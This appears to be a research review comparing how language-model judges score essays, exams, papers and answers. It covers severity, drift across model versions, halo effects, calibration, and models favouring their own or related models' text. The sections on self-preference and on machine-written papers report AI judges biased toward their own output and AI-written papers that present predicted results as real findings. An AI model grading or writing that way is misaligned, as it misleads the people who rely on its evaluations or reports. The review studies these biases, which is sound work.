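Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays lower on average than the human markers did. The table shows six of the judges, including those with the highest and lowest values on each measure.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
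| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The correlations all lie between 0.47 and 0.56, so they barely reflect the 219-point spread. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of the twelve models, but its essay scores are 147 points below the human ones.

A constant offset doesn't change how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores, but it can change which essays reach a pass mark. In this invented example, judge B gives every essay 160 points less than judge A, and both correlate with the human scores at 0.53.

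| Essay | Human score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 610 | 450 |
| 2 | 560 | 540 | 380 |
| 3 | 620 | 700 | 540 |
| 4 | 680 | 580 | 420 |
| 5 | 760 | 720 | 560 |

With a pass mark of 600, the human marker passes essays 3, 4 and 5. Judge A passes essays 1, 3 and 5, and Judge B passes none.

The real judges produced similar results. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli repeated the comparison on one of the four English tasks, using one trained rater's scores as the standard. Depending on the judge, between 11% and 86% of all the essays passed on this rater's score but failed on the judge's, with a median of 66%. For the other trained rater, the figure was 4%.

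The two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range on any English task, while the gap between the highest and lowest averages among the 11 model judges was 15% to 33%. This comparison favours the trained raters, because the widest gap among 11 raters will normally be larger than the gap between two. Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead and found that the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

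Developers often choose a judge by its agreement with human scores, so Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best. The study measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and compared the rankings before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. This result, the first of two null results among the registered tests, is weak evidence that severity has no effect on the ranking, because the judges' kappas only ranged from 0.18 to 0.38 and the test would have missed any reversal below that threshold.

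### Severity depends on the task and the instructions

A judge that is strict on one task may not be strict on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest judge of the Portuguese essays, ranked sixth of 11 for strictness on the English ones. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but its English scores were below the human scores by an average of 19% of the scoring range, making it slightly stricter than Sonnet. The two collections differ in language, genre, scale and human graders, so the study can't isolate the cause.

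A judge's severity also depends on the form of the request. When the judges gave each Portuguese essay one overall score instead of five sub-scores, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Paraphrasing the rubric mostly preserved the judges' order from strict to lenient in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89), but much less so in English (0.56).

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) varied the wording of the prompt used to grade answers to computer-science exams. With a neutral prompt, the open-weight model GLM-4 32B had an average bias of +0.5 marks. A prompt asking for strict marking moved the bias to −9.4, and a lenient one moved it to +5.0. Asking for rigorous marking had almost no effect, although a person might take "strict" and "rigorous" to mean much the same.

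A gap between two models' scores can come from the grading procedure. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), Claude Fable 5 re-marked 40 chat-based exams and matched GPT-5.2's original grade in only 35% of cases. Repeating the re-marking with GPT-5.2 showed that the gap came from the grading method rather than from a difference in severity between the models. The original system graded each exam in increments and gave students too much credit for points prompted by detailed follow-up questions.

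Newer models also differ in how strictly they grade. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models write small research projects and grade one another's work against a 26-item rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol gave the lowest marks, averaging 55% and 57%, while the marks given by Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 78%. In Sunkavalli's study, by contrast, Haiku was the strictest judge of the English essays.

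For a given writer's first drafts, the highest and lowest of the seven graders' average scores differed by 28 percentage points on average. When one grader marked the same draft three times, its highest and lowest marks differed by 6 points. The gap between graders was therefore nearly five times as large. If scores were normally distributed with the same underlying spread in both cases, it would be only about 1.6 times as large, because seven scores tend to cover a wider range than three.

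Some of the 28 points may reflect missed faults rather than leniency. Under the rubric, any project that presents simulated data as real scores zero, and many of Haiku's drafts did this. GPT-6 Sol gave those drafts an average of 0% and Haiku itself gave them 54%, the widest gap for any writer. The other six graders' marks correlated at 0.78 to 0.99. Graders could probably agree on the order of the projects more easily than on the order of essays, because some projects ran properly and others did not run at all.

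A judge's severity may also differ between weak and strong texts. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a marker scored too low by mistake, and any independent judge will tend to score those higher.

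The English essays allowed a fairer check because Sunkavalli could sort them by one rater's scores and compare the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still pulled scores towards the middle on two of the four tasks. They showed no such pattern on the third task, and they spread the scores further apart on the fourth.

### Why more runs do not fix a strict judge

Nine of the 12 judges needed only one run to reach a dependability of 0.80, a common standard for repeatability, and the other three needed two. To assess accuracy, Sunkavalli compared the judges' errors with the typical difference between the two trained raters. Even after averaging three runs, the best judge's error was smaller than that difference on only one of the four English tasks, so the prediction that averaged scores would reach human-level accuracy failed.

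A judge's typical error after averaging $k$ runs, its root-mean-square error, has three sources:

$$\text{error}^2 = b^2 + d^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}$$

Here $b$ is the judge's average offset from the human scores, $d$ is its lasting disagreement with those scores on particular essays, and $s$ is the standard deviation of its run-to-run noise. Only the last term shrinks with more runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 243 points on the Portuguese essays after three runs, with an offset of 189. If its noise was typical of the panel, a single run would have an error of about 246, and infinitely many runs would lower it only to about 242. Removing the offset would reduce the three-run error to about 153.

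Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the differences in severity between judges either. Going from 0.7 to 0 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

### Halo

Halo occurs when a marker's general impression of a text influences sub-scores that should be scored independently. A marker who admires an essay's argument may give its grammar a higher mark than it deserves. Halo is hard to measure because people who argue well often write good sentences too, so a fair marker's sub-scores also correlate.

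Sunkavalli therefore used a Rasch model to predict each sub-score and checked whether the prediction errors correlated. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one criterion also tends to do so on the others, that suggests a halo effect.

On the Portuguese essays, the leftover correlation averaged 0.26 across the judges. For the human raters, who gave sub-scores on two of the English tasks, it was between 0 and 0.07 on one task and 0.26 on the other. The judges appeared to show a stronger halo effect than people in this registered comparison, but they exceeded the required margin by only 0.016, and the test compared Portuguese competencies with English ones.

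In a follow-up, the judges gave sub-scores for the same English essays that the people had marked, and a single model covered both groups. The result reversed:

| English task | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures are much higher than in the first analysis, although the people's scores are the same. Adding the judges to the statistical model changed its predictions, and therefore the differences between predicted and actual scores. Because the measure depends so much on the comparison group, it can't settle whether people or language models show more halo. The follow-up was also not part of the registered plan, and Sunkavalli concedes that it might not have been run if the first result had been different.

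Reducing a judge's halo effect is easier than comparing it with people's. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges.

### New versions of the same model

Upgrading to a provider's newer model can change severity as much as switching to another company's model. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average score by more than chance would explain. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised the average by 45 points, but moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. The average score from Nova 2 Lite was 125 points higher than from Nova Lite. The average was 71 points lower from Llama 4 Maverick than from Llama 3.3 70B, and 19 points lower from Claude Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5.

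The second null result was for Sunkavalli's prediction that these upgrades would show "silent drift", in which severity shifts while agreement with human scores stays the same. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases. Someone who monitors agreement would therefore often notice that a judge had changed, but not whether it had become stricter or more lenient.

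Because Sunkavalli reached every model through one hosted service, some of the shifts could come from the provider's serving software. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by running three pairs of open-weight models from fixed files. The judges scored research proposals, and the study describes a judge's score for text $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

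where $z(x)$ is a list of assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w$ is the weight given to each criterion, $b$ is an offset, and $g$ converts the total to the scoring scale. If only $b$ changes, every text moves in the same direction and the order stays the same. A change in $w$ can make texts swap places, and if $g$ becomes flat, different texts receive the same score.

The three upgrades roughly matched these three cases. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient on the strongest third, so the average barely moved. That could be an improvement, because Gemma 4 also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

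Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher and found that it doesn't hold as a general rule. In a further test through OpenAI's service, however, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. Whether a newer model is harsher or more lenient seems to depend on the particular upgrade.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. Twenty models released between February and November 2026 reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and rated each from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The table shows the share of papers that each of 11 models rated 3 or 4, based on the same 24 papers apart from a few exclusions.

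| Reviewer | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share above the line fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. Ninety-five papers moved below the line and none moved above it. Re-running either version on the smaller set moved only one paper across the line.

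These percentages make the change in severity look larger than it is. Almost every rating was a 2 or a 3, so a fall of 52 percentage points corresponds to about half a rating point, or 17% of the scale. Sunkavalli's largest version shift was 13% of its scale. The consequences are large here because the acceptance cutoff falls between 2 and 3, the only two ratings the models regularly use.

Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not make the two Opus versions agree. Opus 5.5 still rated 12% of the smaller set a 3 or 4, while the share for Opus 4.6 rose to 92%.

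To find where the gap arose, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' critiques and had each version rate both sets without seeing the papers. On 79 papers, switching from Opus 4.6's critiques to Opus 5.5's lowered the share of favourable ratings by 35 percentage points, even though Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 when rating a critique alone. Another large part of the gap arose because Opus 4.6 was far more generous in its full reviews than its critiques seemed to justify.

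Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version. GPT-6.1 Sol checked both versions' points against 30 of the papers and found 83% of the newer version's supported, compared with 87% of the older one's. So the newer version's lower ratings may partly reflect a more thorough reading, although the checker was also a language model. Guo also registered tests against the conference's final decisions, which were due on 16 December 2026.

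An upgrade can change a judge's accuracy as well as its severity. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured accuracy in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, mostly on choices between two texts. A judge's severity largely cancels out in these choices because it applies to both texts. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

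Moving from the 1.7 to the 4 billion parameter Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs, and also raised it on a sample of human votes about chatbot answers. None of the other 16 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a clear difference. On a third dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest. Stronger judges showed less position bias, but the newest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places.

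Two releases can have similar accuracy and still return different verdicts. If an upgrade corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 50 new ones, accuracy stays the same even though 100 verdicts have changed. The test that Yang and colleagues used compares the number of corrected mistakes with the number of new ones, so it would detect no difference in this case.

### Calibration and monitoring

The simplest form of human-anchored calibration subtracts the judge's average offset on a small set of human-scored texts, called anchors. Sunkavalli tested this on Portuguese essays not used for calibration. The judges' average error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so using more than 30 added little. Stretching or compressing the scale as well reduced the error to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores overfitted the anchors and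 reduced the error only to 178.

Even after correction with 100 anchors, about a quarter of Nova Lite's pass/fail decisions at the 600-point mark disagreed with the human standard, which is itself imperfect. The share of essays it wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. Subtracting an offset can't change how a judge scores one essay relative to another.

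*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* found that models can still disagree considerably with human raters after a correction for severity, or how harshly each judge scores. It used a Rasch model to make this correction for 17 small judges that had scored news summaries, and the resulting quality estimates correlated with the human ones at only 0.37. The correlation was 0.69 with only the larger judges and expert human raters.

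Calibration can also make scores worse. After the Gemma upgrade, every conversion from old scores to new ones that Zhang and Yang tried did worse than leaving the scores alone, because scores had shifted in opposite directions for weak and strong proposals. They propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use. They advise against using the new judge if its scores have bunched on one value, and recommend rescoring if the order of the texts has changed by more than it does on a re-run. They recommend calibration only if neither problem appears. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, though the audit also gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of models.

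A smaller check is enough to detect a shift in severity. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. Pairing the scores removes the differences in quality between essays, which would otherwise hide the shift. For four of the five version changes, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting the shift. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift between the Opus versions, took about 100 essays.

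Without such a check, switching judges can make it look as if the writing has changed. A school that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if they wrote as well as before. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of this false decline on average, and kept it within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the same problem in automated testing, where a falling score can result from either a worse AI system or a stricter judge.

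If only the ranking matters, each version can have its own cut-off. Guo ranked papers by each Opus version's estimate of where they stood among all submissions, then took the top 30%. The two versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when selection depended on a rating of 3 or 4. Their agreement with the human reviewers' ratings did not clearly improve.

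## Do models prefer text written by themselves or by related models?

Severity affects all of a judge's scores, so calibration can largely remove it. Self-preference affects only the scores a judge gives its own texts and is harder to detect. If a model scores its own text above all others, it may be biased, or its text may be better. To separate the two explanations, researchers model each score as the sum of text quality, judge severity, noise and a self-preference term that applies only when the judge wrote the text.

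In an invented example, a judge gives its own text 8.0 and other models' texts an average of 7.0. Outside judges give the same texts 7.8 and 7.0. The judge's raw gap is 1.0 point and the outside judges' gap is 0.8, so the judge's excess preference for its own text is only 0.2 points.

If the judge scored everything one point lower, its scores would be 7.0 and 6.0, and the excess would still be 0.2. But someone who looked only at the judge's own text would compare 7.0 with 7.8 and wrongly conclude that the judge was harsh on its own text.

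Even the 0.2 may not be self-preference. A judge that spreads its scores 25% more widely than the outside judges would turn their gap of 0.8 into 1.0 without favouring anyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allow for this with a regression. Leaving out constants for the scoring criteria, judge $j$'s score for text $x$ is

$$s_j(x) = \delta_j + \beta_j\,Q(x) + \gamma_j\,O_j(x) + \lambda_j\,F_j(x) + \varepsilon$$

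Here $Q(x)$ is the text's quality, $\delta_j$ is the judge's severity and $\beta_j$ is how strongly its scores respond to quality. $O_j(x)$ is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the self-preference. $F_j(x)$ is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, so $\lambda_j$ is the family preference.

The answer depends on what is used in place of $Q$. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the choices of three outside models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with seven other judges' rankings of that answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison between families of models.

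Quality is easier to establish on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wei-Lin Chen and others, which found that some apparent self-preference on such tasks occurs because the model's own answers are better. Essays and opinions can't be checked this way, so the studies below all rely on somebody's judgement of quality.

### Human scores as the standard

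Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries. Three trained people scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models scored the same answers with the same rubric.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings explained. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially for faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to the source material.

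The effects were small, but the models' scores were also close together. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-preference was comparable to the 0.02 difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could decide which of the two ranks higher.

Noise in the human scores may have exaggerated the pattern. Krippendorff's alpha for the three raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Controlling for a noisy measure of quality removes only part of the real quality difference between texts, and the rest can appear in the regression as self-preference. Models that write well would then seem biased towards their own texts, and models that write poorly would seem biased against theirs. The negative result for Llama 3 8B fits this explanation, since it was one of the two weakest writers in the study.

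It can't easily explain everything, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than GPT-4o, also favoured its own answers. The main results also held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from models in another family.

### Outside models as the standard

Chen and colleagues had each judge choose between its own answer and another model's, presenting each pair in both orders. They measured bias as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate those answers received when GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 judged them jointly. The three models' joint verdict agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100 comparisons.

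Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while outside models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Although Qwen chose its own answers more than half the time, it was, if anything, biased against them.

Smaller models appeared much more biased. Against the same Llama opponent, the excess was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models favor their own text less.

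A judge that can't tell good answers from bad could produce the same pattern. If it chose at random, it would pick its own answer 50% of the time. If the outside models preferred a tiny model's answers in only 8% of comparisons, random choice by that model would produce an excess of 42 percentage points without any favouritism. For weak writers, the measure therefore can't distinguish favouritism from poor judgement.

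Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, addressed this problem by testing whether each of 20 judges could pick the better of two answers when the difference was large, and by measuring self-preference only on pairs of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers beforehand, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale.

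Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a preselected answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. The table shows five judges that passed the competence test.

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the preselected answer in both orders | Difference, percentage points |
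|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Thirteen of the 20 judges passed the test by choosing the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of them favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Models that wrote better answers did not consistently judge more fairly.

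"Equal quality" here means equal according to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those two models overrate Claude's answers, a Claude judge that scores the answers correctly will look biased against itself. When human experts checked a set of deliberately difficult pairs, they agreed with the classification of equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

Ansari and colleagues tested eight newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model answered every question, then scored the eight unlabelled answers to each question and ranked them from best to worst.

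The main measure was the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Ranking removes differences in severity between judges, because strict and lenient judges must assign the same eight ranks. The average ranks below follow from the published win rates and rank differences.

| Judge | Own answer's average place, ranked by itself | Ranked by the other seven | Difference in places | Difference in score, 0–5 scale |
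|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This gap varied far more between judges than between medical specialties. In a second test, on 200 simulated patient consultations, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

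GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It probably scored everything strictly, like the stricter judge in the invented example. It was one of the most self-preferring judges in the study, but the score difference alone would make it look like the least self-preferring.

Measuring self-preference by rank also has limits. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place. Its self-preference of 0.97 is therefore almost the maximum and can't be compared directly with Sol's 2.94. A judge that ranked answers at random would place an answer that the other judges ranked seventh between fourth and fifth on average, so some of the Qwen judges' apparent self-preference may be inaccuracy.

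A judge that ranks its own answer higher than the panel does may also be right. A model that considers a certain drug the best treatment will recommend it in its answer, then mark that answer as accurate. No physicians had yet checked the rankings, so the study can't show how often the higher ranking was justified. Each judge also ran only once per condition, although random noise would mostly cancel out over 620 questions.

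Self-preference varies even among models from the same developer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers in *Play Favorites*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own in the equal-quality test, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own higher on medical questions. Results for a single model can also differ between studies. GPT-4o favoured itself in *Play Favorites*, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *UDA* that it rated its own answers 38% below the average rating from other judges. In the same study, GLM-4-Flash rated its own answers 90% above that average.

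The size of those percentages means little because Zhang and colleagues calculated them from Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Only the differences between Elo ratings have a fixed meaning. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentages without changing the order or the predicted winners. The change of direction is still a reason to measure self-preference on the task at hand rather than rely on a model's result from another study.

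### Preference for related models

Awuni and colleagues isolated family preference by never having a judge evaluate its own text. They used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements.

The researchers recorded how often each judge supported each family. If swapping the order of a pair reversed the verdict, each side got half a win. A simple test for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, with 62.0% support for Qwen and an average of 46.0% for the other families. The Yi judge looked neutral, with 49.7% for Yi and an average of 50.1% for the others.

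But Qwen wrote the best answers of the four families and Yi the worst, so this comparison mostly measures quality. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family:

| Family of the writer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
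| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Llama difference was calculated from unrounded figures. All four judges favoured text from their own model family, and the Yi judge was as biased as the Qwen judge. Correcting for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs did not reduce this bias, though the two people whose labels the researchers used agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they judged.

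The true preference may be larger, because in 55.4% of cases the verdict reversed when the order was swapped, and those cases added nothing to the measured differences. Among only the verdicts that didn't reverse, the average difference was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. But some judges contributed many more of those verdicts than others, so 21.1 points isn't a corrected estimate.

*Play Favorites* found family preference among Claude and GPT judges but not among Llama or Mistral ones. Awuni and colleagues, however, found a modest family preference in Llama 3.1 models, which are closely related to the Llama 3 models tested in *Play Favorites*. The two studies used different tasks and methods, which may explain the disagreement.

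The medical study also points to a substantial family preference. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each answer's own author. If both of their averages weight all judges and answers equally, however, simple algebra can separate the two effects. Let $a$ be the author's advantage over judges from other families and $b$ the advantage from the other model in the author's family. One of the seven judges in the original comparison was that relative, so

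$$a - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a+b}{2} = 1.27$$

The solution is about 1.4 places for $a$ and 1.2 for $b$. On average, a related model favored a text nearly as much as the model that wrote it, so replacing one GPT-5.6 model with the other as judge would probably remove little of the bias.

### Recognition or familiarity?

Early research proposed two explanations for why models prefer their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own summaries and preferred them, which suggested that judges favour text because they identify it as theirs. The same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri linked the preference to familiarity. They found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, which is text to which the judge assigns a high probability.

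A judge's perplexity on a text is 1 divided by the typical probability it assigns to each successive token. Awuni and colleagues calculated it for the first 400 characters of each answer. The typical probability was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family, which gives a perplexity of about 2, and about 25% for answers from other families, which gives a perplexity of about 4.

Judges also tended to support the answer to which they assigned a higher probability. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the coefficient for family preference by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The preference is therefore closely associated with familiarity, but the calculation doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of it. Training could give a model both a habit of writing a certain way and a tendency to rate such writing highly.

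Chen and colleagues came closer to a causal test by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style while keeping their content. The excess win rate fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B model. Both were versions without the final training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The drop fits the familiarity explanation. But if the rewriting also made the answers more equal in quality, the smaller model's excess would shrink anyway, because a judge that picks at random has no excess when the two answers are equally good.

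There is weaker evidence that judges favour their own answers because they explicitly recognise them. In the medical study, showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced their self-preference. If recognition caused the preference, the labels should have increased it, unless the judges already recognised their own answers without them, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

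### Do the usual remedies work?

In the same experiment, hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not reduce self-preference. On the 200 questions Ansari and colleagues used for this test, self-preference averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The style and content that a judge prefers remain visible in anonymous answers, though hiding the names may still be sensible for other reasons.

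A scoring rubric also did little to reduce self-preference. The judges' self-preference was 1.26 places on 100 questions without the rubric and 1.22 on all 620 questions with it. This was a mild test, because the rubric named only five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and the judges' rankings did not have to follow their rubric scores. A stricter rubric might have had more effect, but Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) in which self-preference persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

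Changing how the judge reaches its verdict may help more. Yang, Hu and colleagues took four judges that strongly preferred their own text and had them choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The overall winner was the text that won on most of these criteria. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased it.

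Most of that improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. Self-preference in the other three judges must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

A judge from a model family that wrote none of the texts cannot favor its own relatives, but its own severity and preferences still affect its judgments. A panel of judges from different families can partly balance these preferences, but Zhang and colleagues warn that consensus can also reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

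With enough human scores, a user can instead estimate self-preference and family preference and subtract them from the model's scores, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. The estimates apply only to texts similar to those the humans scored. In their data, self-preference was generally larger for open-ended questions than for summaries.

### Do model reviewers favour machine-written papers?

If most models prefer model-written text, human writers could be at a disadvantage whichever model is the judge. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a preference in a simulated scientific conference. The study used 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, and papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. A DeepSeek model then reviewed all of them.

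The model reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were closer, at 6.21 and 5.94 out of 10, and the acceptance threshold was 6. The writer and the reviewer came from the same developer, so a preference for related models' text could explain this result. But reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern, which suggests a broader preference for machine-written text.

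To check whether the machine-written papers were better, the researchers asked people to compare the 15 pairs with the largest gaps between the reviewer's scores. Presumably, nearly all of these gaps favoured the machine-written paper. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Selecting the largest gaps also tends to select the reviewer's largest mistakes, so people and the reviewer probably disagree more on these 15 pairs than across the whole set.

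A more basic defect of the machine-written papers is that their experiments were never run. Real experiments would have taken too long, so the writing system predicted the results and presented them as findings. High scores therefore went to papers with invented evidence, which a reviewer can't easily detect from the finished paper alone.

In a better test of style, Li and colleagues had a model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving their content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had polished 40% of the text. Some of that gain may be deserved, because polishing can make a paper clearer. But the 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the original 0.28-point gap between machine-written and human papers, so style could account for much of that gap.

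It is less certain which features of style the reviewers reward. The machine-written papers were shorter and had greater lexical diversity, measured as the share of words and phrases that are distinct. That share falls as a text gets longer and repeats common words, so the greater diversity may be partly due to the shorter length.

Subject matter may also affect the scores. The model reviewer gave lower scores to human papers whose abstracts had more negative words, such as papers about risks, bias or limitations. Machine-written papers on similar subjects kept a positive tone and did not receive lower scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the reviewer penalises critical framing, but they compared existing papers rather than rewriting the same paper in both tones, so the papers may have differed in other ways.

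## Does a critique depend on who seems to be asking and on what came before?

Most of the comparisons so far used requests that gave no information about the person asking. People who paste a draft into a chat window often add that they wrote it or like it. If such a remark raises the score by a point, it does so in every run, so repeating the same prompt can't reveal this feedback sycophancy.

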